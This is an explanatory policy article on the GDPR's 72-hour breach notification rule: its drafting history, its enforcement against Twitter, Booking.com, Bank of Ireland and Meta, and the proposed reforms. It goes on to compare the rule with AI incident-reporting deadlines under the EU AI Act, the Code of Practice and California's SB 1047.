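# The GDPR's 72-hour breach notification rule as a template for AI incident reporting

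## What the 72-hour rule requires and where it came from

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 33 requires an organisation that suffers a personal data breach to notify a regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Lawmakers and researchers have since used the same deadline when deciding how quickly an AI company should report that something has gone wrong, although the EU's own AI Act mostly allows longer. The deadline is the best-known part of the rule, but its effect depends heavily on when the clock starts and how little the first report has to contain.

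### Article 33 step by step

A personal data breach is a security failure through which an organisation loses, destroys, alters or discloses personal data, or lets somebody see them without authorisation. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) sets out how the EU's national data protection regulators, acting together as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), interpret Article 33. The guidelines also count a loss of access to data as a breach, so the term covers a mislaid USB stick and ransomware that locks a customer file, as well as theft by hackers. Article 33 does not cover an attack that affects no personal data, however serious.

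The duty to notify falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. It reports to its supervisory authority, the national data protection regulator. If the processing crosses borders within the EU, it reports only to one lead authority. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects a company with no establishment in the EU to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live.

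The controller must notify unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A typical exception is the loss of a strongly encrypted laptop when the controller still holds the key and has another copy of the data. If someone later finds a flaw in the encryption, the controller may have to notify after all. The risk also depends on context. A media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours because of a power cut probably has nothing to report, but a hospital that loses access to patient records for the same few hours may have to cancel operations, and so may well have to notify.

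The report itself is short. It must:

- describe the breach, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible
- name a contact, usually the data protection officer
- set out the likely consequences
- list what the controller has done or proposes to do

Nothing on that list requires the controller to identify a root cause. Article 33(4) also lets the controller send missing information later, "in phases", and the EDPB suggests that the first report should mention that more will follow. A controller can also withdraw a report. In one of the guidelines' examples, a company reports a lost USB stick and then finds it misfiled on its own premises. The regulators say there is no penalty for a false alarm of this kind.

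A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must still notify and give reasons for the delay. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a guide by a Munich IT lawyer, warns that a few keywords are not enough explanation. Helbing also stresses that 72 hours is an outer limit. The main duty is to notify "without undue delay", so a controller that could report after ten hours should do so. The EDPB accepts some delay when a controller discovers a series of very similar breaches and reports them together, but it does not want this to become regular practice.

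Article 33(5) requires the controller to keep an internal record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. The record covers the facts of the breach, its effects and the steps taken in response. The regulator can ask to see the record, and would otherwise have little way to check a decision not to report.

Article 34 separately requires the controller to notify the people whose data are involved, but only when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. It must do so "without undue delay", with no deadline in hours. The threshold is higher partly so that people don't get so many warnings that they learn to ignore them. The notice should include advice on how they can protect themselves. Where the danger is immediate, as with identity theft, the controller may have to warn them even before it notifies the regulator. Lawyers sometimes confuse the two thresholds.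 For example, a table by the law firm Kennedys, *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*, wrongly gives high risk as the test for notifying the regulator.

Failure to notify falls in the GDPR's lower penalty tier, which Article 83(4) caps at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Web guides get this wrong too. GDPR Explorer's *GDPR Article 33 Explained*, for instance, puts Article 33 in the higher tier, which reaches €20 million or 4%. A company's total fine can still exceed the fine for the missing report alone, because the EDPB treats poor security as a separate infringement, and an unreported breach often exposes poor security as well. German law softens this a little. According to Thomas Helbing, prosecutors there need the consent of the person who had to make a notification before they can use it against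 that person.

### When the clock starts

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when the intrusion occurs or the first odd log entry appears. According to the EDPB, a controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After the first alert, it may carry out "a short period of investigation", during which it does not yet count as aware. The EDPB's guidelines do not define "short", but under them the investigation should begin as soon as possible and run long only in exceptional cases.

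Suppose a retailer's monitoring system raises an alert on Monday at 18:00. The retailer must investigate, but the 72 hours have not started. They start on Tuesday at 10:00, when engineers confirm that an intruder has copied customer records and the retailer is therefore aware of the breach. Its first report is due by Friday at 10:00. By then it may know only that the intruder reached the order database, that the database holds records on roughly 40,000 customers, and that staff have closed the account the intruder used. It reports those facts and says that it is still investigating. Two weeks later, the investigators work out how the intruder got in and which records the intruder copied, and the retailer sends those details as the second phase of its report.

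Thomas Helbing, following guidance from the Bavarian data protection commissioner, starts the 72-hour period at the next full hour, so a confirmation at 10:10 on Tuesday would set the deadline at 11:00 on Friday. Weekends and public holidays count, so a company that confirms a breach at 18:50 on a Friday has until 19:00 on Monday.

Suppose nobody at the retailer opens Monday's alert for a week. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller must act on any initial alert, and if it fails to act in good time and a breach did occur, the regulator may treat this as a failure to notify. This largely rules out the argument that the 72 hours began only when somebody looked. The guidelines do not specify when the 72 hours would start for an ignored alert, so the regulator must judge when a competent investigation would have established that there was a breach. Failing to look may also infringe Article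 32, the GDPR's security rule, which covers the ability to detect breaches.

A second gap opens when the data are held by a processor, an organisation that handles them on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud host or a payroll firm. The processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", but the rule sets no number of hours, and the processor does not have to assess the risk first. In principle, the controller counts as aware only once the processor has told it. So if a cloud host confirmed the retailer's breach on Tuesday at 10:00 but did not tell the retailer until Thursday at 10:00, the retailer could notify on Sunday morning, five days after the host knew, and still be on time. The host might have broken its own duty to notify without undue delay. Controllers can narrow the gap by requiring early notice in the contract, and the EDPB recommends that processors promptly send the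 information they have and provide the rest later.

### Where the number came from

Compulsory breach notification spread first in the United States. A California law in force since 2003 required businesses to tell residents when an intruder had obtained their unencrypted personal information, and other states passed similar laws. These laws focused on notifying the people affected. California's original law required prompt notice but set no deadline in hours.

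The EU began with telecoms, where a 2009 directive required telephone and internet providers to report breaches to a national authority. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 611/2013* (2013) set the deadline at 24 hours after detection, where feasible, for all breaches, even harmless ones. The deadline was less strict than it sounds, because a mere suspicion did not count as detection and a provider without the full facts could send a short first report. A second report was due within three days of the first, which could be up to four days after detection. If facts were still missing then, the provider could explain why and send them later.

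By then the Commission had put the same 24-hour deadline in its January 2012 draft of the GDPR. The draft extended the duty to notify from telecoms providers to all data controllers and, like the telecoms regulation, had no exception for low-risk breaches.

The 72-hour figure appeared within weeks. In March 2012 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, asked for a "more realistic time limit" and gave 72 hours as an example. It warned that too strict a deadline might make the notification duties less effective. In December 2012 Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member of the European Parliament steering the bill, proposed 72 hours in a draft report because notifying within 24 is "not always feasible". Both argued against 24 hours, but neither explained why the limit should be 72 hours rather than 48 or 96, or offered evidence on how long it takes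 to investigate a breach.

Parliament's position of March 2014, reproduced in a note of the Council of the European Union (2014), then removed the deadline in hours from the article. A 72-hour limit appeared only in the explanatory recitals, as a presumption about what "without undue delay" meant. The same text allowed reporting in phases.

The member states' governments in the Council cared at least as much about which breaches had to be reported as about the deadline. Bloomberg Law's *EU Proposals for Dealing with Data Security Breaches* describes a leaked Irish draft of May 2013 that combined a 72-hour deadline with a higher reporting threshold. The Council's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a negotiating note from August of that year, listed breach notification among the duties that only a "very high" level of risk should trigger. It also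 cited the need to cut compliance costs across that chapter of the law. By 2015, according to Lexgo's *EU data protection regulation*, the Council's common position was to require notification within 72 hours, but only for high-risk breaches.

The final Article 33 states the 72-hour limit in the article itself and sets the reporting threshold between the Council's "high risk" and the Commission's "every breach". Controllers therefore had more time and fewer breaches to report than under the 2012 draft. The United Kingdom has since extended the 72-hour limit to telecoms providers in its amended version of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 611/2013* (2013). The limit may not last in the GDPR, since the Commission has proposed raising it to 96 hours (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*).

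### Several deadlines for one incident

Newer EU cybersecurity laws keep the 72-hour deadline but make it the second of three reporting deadlines. The NIS2 directive covers operators of critical services, such as energy suppliers and hospitals. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices, who have had to report since 11 September 2026. The nearest American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022.

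| Law | Trigger | First report | Next report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the 72-hour report |
| DORA | A major incident in systems that support critical functions | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and no later than 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the latest intermediate report |
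| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | Vulnerability: 14 days after a fix is available. Incident: one month after the 72-hour report |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Promptly, when substantial new facts emerge | No fixed date |

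A separate Commission regulation from 2025 sets DORA's reporting deadlines. CIRCIA's deadlines do not apply until the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a final rule in force. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and in 2025 moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

These laws require different information at each deadline. Under NIS2, according to Kennedys, organizations send an early warning at 24 hours and an assessment of severity and impact at 72 hours, but can leave the likely root cause for the final report. The GDPR sets one fixed deadline and requires any remaining information to follow, with no fixed date.

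One incident can trigger several of these deadlines. The privacy lawyer Georgia Chatzitheodorou, in *Four clocks, one incident*, counts four for software sold around medical devices: the GDPR, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the medical-device rules. They start at different moments and for different organisations. A data centre operator is often the first to know what happened, yet under the GDPR it is almost always only a processor. Chatzitheodorou worries more about the wording of the first filing than about the timing, because it may become the official account that regulators and customers check every later filing against. A company that expects this has a reason to say as little in its first report as the law allows, which is a problem for a system that relies on early, rough reports.

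## What enforcement showed, 2018 to 2026

Organisations in Europe now send regulators roughly 160,000 breach notifications a year. This estimate is based on the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which reports a daily average of 443 for the year to 27 January 2026. The survey covers the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK, which kept the GDPR in its own law after Brexit. The daily average was 335 two years earlier and 363 one year earlier, so the latest rise, of 22%, ended a long plateau.

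These numbers are rough because some countries publish nothing and many supplied figures for only part of the year, which DLA Piper scaled up. In the year to January 2025, Dutch organisations sent 33,471 notifications and German ones 27,829, although Germany has more than four times as many people (DLA Piper, 2025). The Dutch are unlikely to suffer five times as many breaches per head, so reporting habits also seem to differ a lot between countries.

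Nobody has established why the total jumped. The 2026 survey mentions geopolitical tension driving more attacks, press coverage of incidents, and new reporting laws such as NIS2 and DORA, which may have made more companies think about notification. The timing fits the new laws fairly well, since DORA began to apply in January 2025, just before the survey year started. In a press release, *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026), DLA Piper put more weight on attacks but conceded that the link was "not strictly causal".

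A year earlier, when the total had barely moved, the firm suggested that organisations had become wary of reporting because a notification can lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. Fear of fines can't easily explain the later jump, because fines came to about €1.2 billion in both years. That fear could still be keeping the total below the true number of breaches. The number of notifications depends on both how often breaches happen and how willing companies are to report them, so a rise may mean worse security, better compliance or both.

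### Four decisions on late or incomplete reports

Regulators have also fined companies for how they gave notice of breaches. Ireland's Data Protection Commission made three of the four decisions below. It is the lead authority for many American technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Dublin.

| Company | When the 72 hours started | When it reported | What was wrong | Fine |
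|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3 January 2019 at the latest | 8 January 2019 | About two days late; inadequate internal record | €450,000 |
| Booking.com | 13 January 2019 | 7 February 2019 | 22 days late | €475,000 |
| Bank of Ireland | Separately for each breach | 22 reports, November 2018 to June 2019 | Some reports late, some short of detail | €463,000, including fines for poor security and for failures to tell customers promptly |
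| Meta | No finding of lateness | 28 September 2018 | Report left out required facts; inadequate internal record | €11 million, out of €251 million in total |

The Twitter case depended on when the controller became aware of the breach. The controller was Twitter's Irish company, and its processor was the American parent, Twitter Inc. A bug had made some protected accounts public when their owners changed their email address on an Android phone. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company ('TIC')*, a contractor passed its assessment of the bug to the parent on 29 December 2018, but the parent's security review began only on 2 January, after the holidays. On 3 January staff recognised a potential personal data breach. They then left the data protection officer off the incident ticket, so the Irish company did not learn of the breach until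 7 January. It notified the Commission the next day and argued that it was on time.

The regulator disagreed and held that the Irish company ought to have been aware by 3 January at the latest, because otherwise a controller's duty would depend on whether its processor had met its own. It also refused to accept a weekend and New Year's Day as an excuse. The decision qualifies the EDPB's general position that a controller becomes aware when its processor tells it, since a controller that relies on a badly run process can now be late before anyone has told it about the breach.

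Twitter's €450,000 fine was small compared with the cap of 2% of revenue, which was about $60 million based on its 2018 revenue of about $3 billion. The Irish regulator had proposed a lower fine and raised it only after other EU authorities objected and the EDPB directed an increase.

Booking.com reported its breach far later than Twitter did. According to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach*, criminals had obtained customers' data, including credit card security codes in 97 cases. The company told the affected customers on 4 February and the Dutch authority three days later. Its delay was about ten times as long as Twitter's, but its fine was only €25,000 higher. The two regulators weighed different facts, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little sign that fines are set by the number of days late. The Dutch authority then monitored the company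 more closely, and Privacy-Web later reported that Booking.com was notifying breaches on time, which may have been due to either the fine or the monitoring.

Bank of Ireland disputed what counts as a breach after it sent wrong information about its customers to the Central Credit Register, which lenders consult before approving loans. The bank argued that the reporting duty was not meant to cover every inaccuracy. In *In the matter of Bank of Ireland* (2022), the Data Protection Commission answered that a breach needs no outside attacker, only a system's failure to withstand an incident that altered, lost or exposed personal data. The regulator also refused to make the definition depend on whether the controller's security had been reasonable. Otherwise, a company hit by an unprecedented attack could decide that its defences had been good enough and not report a major loss.

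The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Bank of Ireland Group plc* found that 19 of the 22 reported incidents were breaches, and that the bank infringed Article 33 in 17 of them. *Bank of Ireland fined €463,000 for breaches of GDPR* (Healy and Burke, 2022) notes that the bank initially reported one breach as affecting a single person, when it affected about 47,000.

Attackers exploited a flaw in Facebook between 14 and 28 September 2018, reaching about 29 million accounts. Meta notified quickly, on the 28th, but the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* found that the notification lacked information that Meta "could and should have included" on the nature of the breach, the people and records affected, and the likely consequences. The regulator fined Meta €8 million for these omissions and another €3 million for failing to keep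 a proper record of the breach. Phased reporting therefore lets a controller delay only the information it does not yet have.

The other €240 million was for how Meta had designed the system, including a feature that issued tokens with far too much access to other users' profiles. Reporting failures therefore made up about 4% of the total. Fines for poor security in other cases also tend to be much larger than Article 33 fines. DLA Piper's 2026 survey lists £14 million for Capita, a British outsourcing company from which hackers stole millions of people's data, and £3.07 million for the software supplier Advanced. A German telecoms provider was fined €30 million over weak authentication and €15 million over its supervision of processors.

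Enforcement was also slow. The decision on Twitter came almost two years after the company reported its breach, and the decision on Meta came more than six years after. Any help a 72-hour report gives the people affected therefore has to come long before a fine.

### What the reports are used for

A large share of notifications concern small mistakes. According to the Irish regulator's annual report for 2024, about half of the breaches notified that year were letters, emails and other messages sent to the wrong person. A misdirected medical letter can do real damage, but few of these mistakes need a regulator's help within three days.

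Most reports do not lead to a sanction either. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in *GDPR: One year on* (2019) that it had received around 14,000 breach reports in the first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. It closed more than 12,000 of them. Around 17.5% of the closed cases required the organisation to act, and fewer than 0.5% ended in an improvement plan or a fine. These figures are old and come from a year when organisations were still learning which breaches they had to report.

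The other 82% can still be useful. A regulator that takes no action may have checked that the controller had already fixed the problem. Minor reports can also reveal a pattern when taken together. The Irish inquiry into Bank of Ireland began because the regulator had received 22 notifications about the same data feed, and it ended with an order to change how the bank handled that feed. A single report about one customer's credit record would probably not have led to an inquiry. But somebody has to compare the reports to notice such a pattern, and that gets harder as the number of reports grows.

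Under-reporting is harder to measure, because researchers can count only the concealed breaches that later came to light. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared how the share prices of US-listed companies responded to attacks the companies had disclosed and to attacks they had withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, but by only 0.7% for a disclosed one. They concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were. The study concerns disclosure to investors, and companies may be more candid under Article 33 because a confidential report to a regulator carries less risk to the share price. Still, if the pattern carries over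 even in part, regulators are receiving plenty of reports about misdirected letters and missing some of the worst breaches.

The best-known study of whether notification reduces harm, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), also comes from the US. American states passed their laws in different years, and the study used this variation to compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each state's law, from 2002 to 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and the data cover only thefts that victims reported.

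It is also weak evidence about Article 33, because the state laws, like Article 34, worked by warning people, who could then cancel a card or watch their bank account. A report to a regulator can reduce harm only indirectly, for example if the regulator orders the company to warn its customers or spots the same attack at several companies, or if fear of the regulator leads the company to improve its security beforehand. No study of comparable design has isolated the effect of the 72-hour deadline, and one would be difficult because the rule took effect across the EU on the same day.

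### When a report becomes evidence

The reluctance that DLA Piper suspected is sensible, because a controller reports to the same authority that can fine it for the security failure behind the breach. Twitter stated on its own notification form that it had missed the 72-hour limit and explained why, and the Irish regulator opened its inquiry on that basis. Meta's notification led to inquiries that ended in €240 million of fines for bad design.

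Not reporting is also risky, because regulators can learn of an infringement in other ways. The German telecoms case began with an outside tip, without any notified breach or complaint. Under Article 83(2), regulators setting a fine must also consider how they learned of the infringement and whether the company reported it. But European guidance on fines gives no discount for a notification that the law required. A company that reports promptly avoids a penalty for late notification but may expose itself to a larger one for the infringement its report reveals.

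EU law on self-incrimination gives companies little protection. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that an authority cannot force a company to admit an infringement but can require it to hand over facts. Article 33 mostly requires facts. If an online shop reports that an intruder entered through an administrator's account with no second login step, it has not legally admitted an infringement, but it has given the regulator much of what is needed for a security case.

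In Germany, prosecutors need the notifier's consent to use a breach notification in a criminal case. Section 43(4) of the Federal Data Protection Act extends this protection to administrative fines, which companies are much more likely to face. Without the notifier's consent, an authority cannot use an Article 33 notification, or an Article 34 warning to individuals, in fine proceedings against the notifier or close relatives.

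Section 43(4) protects the notification, but authorities can still punish the underlying conduct. They can build a case on a customer's complaint or a researcher's findings, for example. The section's wording does not settle whether they can also use evidence that the notification led them to. German lawyers have also questioned whether a national law may restrict GDPR fines in this way.

There is also no good evidence that the protection makes companies more forthcoming. German organisations report far fewer breaches per head of population than Dutch ones, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test.

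### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 33 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would:

- extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours
- require a report only when a breach is likely to result in a "high risk" to people
- introduce a common notification template and a list of examples of high-risk breaches, both prepared by the EDPB
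- send all reports through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency

The Commission bases its case on the overlap between reporting laws. It wants companies to report once and authorities to share what they receive. According to Bright Defense, the Commission estimates that its wider digital simplification measures will save up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure does not separate out the savings from the changes to Article 33.

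The extra day would have made little difference in the decided cases, though it has drawn most of the headlines. Twitter would still have been about a day late if the 96 hours were counted from 3 January, and Booking.com would have been three weeks late. Meta met the 72-hour deadline.

The new threshold matters more, because many breaches that companies now have to report would fall below it. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the same test already decides when a controller must warn the people affected. Regulators would therefore receive reports mainly about breaches serious enough for the public to hear of them too, and controllers would record the others only internally.

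That puts more weight on the controller's first assessment, made when it knows least. A company that believes a breach has affected one person, as Bank of Ireland did, is more likely to decide that the risk is not high and not report it. Under the present rule, an inaccurate early report at least alerts the regulator, who can ask questions.

The regulators mostly want the change. In a joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in the EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported both the longer deadline and the higher threshold. They expected a much lighter administrative burden "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data". Their support is significant because they would receive less information under the change, and because they strongly opposed other parts of the package, above all a narrower definition of personal data. The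 summary gives no figures for how many serious cases seemed moderate when first reported to a regulator, which would help test whether protection would be unaffected.

The EDPB adopted a draft of the template in June 2026, with predefined answers and guidance for small organisations that lack a data protection officer, and consulted on it until 5 August. The template could reduce the kind of omission for which Meta paid €8 million, and it does not require a change to the deadline.

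Most of the objections to the reporting plan concern the single entry point. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls for it to cover more laws, including the AI Act, with one template and aligned deadlines. The proposal leaves the NIS2 and DORA deadlines unchanged, so moving the GDPR deadline to 96 hours would mean it no longer matched the 72-hour NIS2 deadline. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects limited benefits because some reporting duties would remain outside the portal and a company could still face proceedings in several countries over the same facts.

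The Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France opposed a central portal. They backed a paper, cited in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), which argued that a shared portal would not fix the differences between the underlying rules. They preferred to harmonise the rules and give companies a central place to find out what they must report. Denmark, by contrast, complained in comments to the Council that the emerging compromise did not simplify enough.

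The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. As Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it replaced the EU portal with an entry point in each country and included steps towards common notification rules. It kept the general direction on breaches, which Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) describes as longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must notify.

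The European Parliament had not settled its position by then. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament agrees on a text. The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold therefore still apply in December 2026. Under the Commission's version, companies would keep reporting directly to their supervisory authority for 18 months after the law entered into force, or 24 if the entry point was not ready, and would then switch to the entry point.

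## How AI proposals and laws chose their deadlines, 2021 to 2026

Researchers called for AI incident reporting years before any law required it. Most modeled their proposals on aviation or medicine. Few discussed how soon a company should have to report an incident, and the deadlines came mainly from legislators.

### What the early proposals borrowed

An early link to data protection appears in a 2023 forum post by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who collected what AI researchers had written about incident reporting. They wanted governments to require reports of certain AI incidents, as governments already did in aviation and for data breaches. They took the wording from a list of policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser, and it mentions neither the GDPR nor a deadline. Muehlhauser was writing about American policy, so he may have meant the state breach laws. But he also suggested that regulators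 could keep many of the reports confidential, which is closer to Article 33 than to state laws designed to warn the public.

Most of the other works in the collection drew on models other than the GDPR. The research group GovAI advised the European Commission in 2020 to consider how drug companies file safety reports with the European Medicines Agency. In 2021 Arnold and Toner, of the Washington think tank CSET, pointed to the US database of aviation accidents and to the centres through which companies share information on cyber threats. In 2023 Kris Shrishak used aviation practice as the basis for a proposed database of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, and would bring limited immunity from fines.

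Aviation appeals to these writers largely because of how it treats those who report. Stein-Perlman and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator realised in the late 1980s that fining airlines for violations found in their own audits would discourage reporting. It then set up programmes that reduce or waive penalties for self-reported problems. Critics see this as industry capturing its regulator, and there is some evidence that the programmes have fallen short of their aims, but they still offer a protection that Article 33 lacks.

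Later proposals drew on similar fields. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, cited aviation and medicine in 2024. In 2025, Wei and Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. That June, an expert report for California's governor on frontier AI policy recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from disease surveillance. It also measures the reporting delay when a database relies on the media. In its data on 75 incidents with self-driving cars, reports came an average of 170 days after the event, a much longer time than the 12 days between a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day one.

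In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 49 of 51 experts agreed that leading AI labs should report accidents and near misses to the state and to other labs. The statement they agreed with did not specify a deadline.

### From 15 days to 72 hours and back

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 gave providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market, 15 days to report incidents. The duty covered only "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

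In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to cut the limit to 72 hours. It also replaced "immediately" with "without undue delay", and extended the duty to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, when they identify an incident themselves. Article 33 of the GDPR uses the same phrase and time limit, so it is the likely source, but the amendment did not mention the GDPR or give a reason for the figure.

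The final Act, adopted in 2024, went back to 15 days and added shorter limits for the worst cases. The negotiators did not explain in the recitals why they dropped 72 hours. One plausible reason is that working out whether an AI system caused a harm often takes longer than confirming that someone has copied a database. Another is that EU law already had a reporting rule for products that injure people, and the negotiators followed it closely.

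### Article 73 and the medical-device rules

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where a suspected link is enough to require a report, and two days for disruption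 of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls places one too low, and the caller dies. The ambulance service tells the provider on 3 March. If the provider suspects on 5 March that the ranking contributed to the death, it must report at once, and no later than 13 March.

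The causal test gives providers some room to delay reporting. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that has not yet connected the two can argue that it isn't aware of a serious incident. Controllers have less room under Article 33 of the GDPR, because they must report a breach even if they don't yet know its cause.

A provider can file an incomplete first report and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A quick software fix can erase the behaviour that investigators need to see. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. Article 33 of the GDPR sets no such limit for data protection regulators.

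Article 73 of the AI Act takes almost all of these rules from the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Article 87 of that regulation has the same causal-link trigger and the same limits of 15, 10 and two days, and it also allows an incomplete initial report. Its Article 89 has the rule against altering the device. The two-day limit covers serious threats to public health in the medical-device rules, while the AI Act applies it to infrastructure and widespread infringements. The medical-device rules are clearly a closer model for Article 73 than the GDPR, whose main influence on the deadline seems to have been through a failed Parliament amendment.

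The AI Act is weaker than the medical rules in at least two places. Under Article 87 of the medical rules, a manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, and Article 73 of the AI Act has no equivalent. The medical rules also apply the 10-day limit to an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, whereas the AI Act allows 15 days for a serious injury. The difference matters little for AI in medical devices, because Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights in those cases, and the medical-device rules cover deaths and injuries.

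### Why Article 73 has little effect yet

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has almost no practical effect so far. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including the ones that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and no system legally falls into that category until the classification rules apply. This is an inference from the text, which doesn't address the point directly.

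Even after those dates, many systems already on the market will remain outside the rule, because the Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030.

The amending regulation also changed who receives some of the reports, but left their time limits the same. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the report will usually go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

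The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

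### Separate deadlines for general-purpose models

Web guides often confuse Article 73 with Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the obvious candidates. According to the National Law Review, the July 2026 changes did not delay these duties, so Article 55 is the rule that matters now for frontier AI companies.

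Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", but doesn't set a number of days. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, consider this a defect, because without a stated period it is unclear when a company has broken the duty.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the missing numbers for companies that sign it. They run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

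- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The 2-, 10- and 15-day limits match those in Article 73. The five-day limit, which Article 73 does not have, covers the kind of event closest to a data breach and allows two days more than the GDPR's 72 hours.

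The Code also covers near misses, but loosely. According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI Office learns of a near miss most quickly through an update to the company's safety documents. The company sends an update only if it has reasonable grounds to think that the event materially undermined its case for the model's safety, and it makes that judgment itself.

The Commission has published a separate reporting template for these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure lawyers a little, but it is not a safe harbour, which would protect companies from penalties based on their own reports.

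### The American state laws

The 72-hour deadline has found more support in the United States. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have given developers of very large models 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The period would have begun when the developer learned of the incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. An incident could have qualified even if no one had been harmed. For example, the theft of a model's weights would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because of which models it covered.

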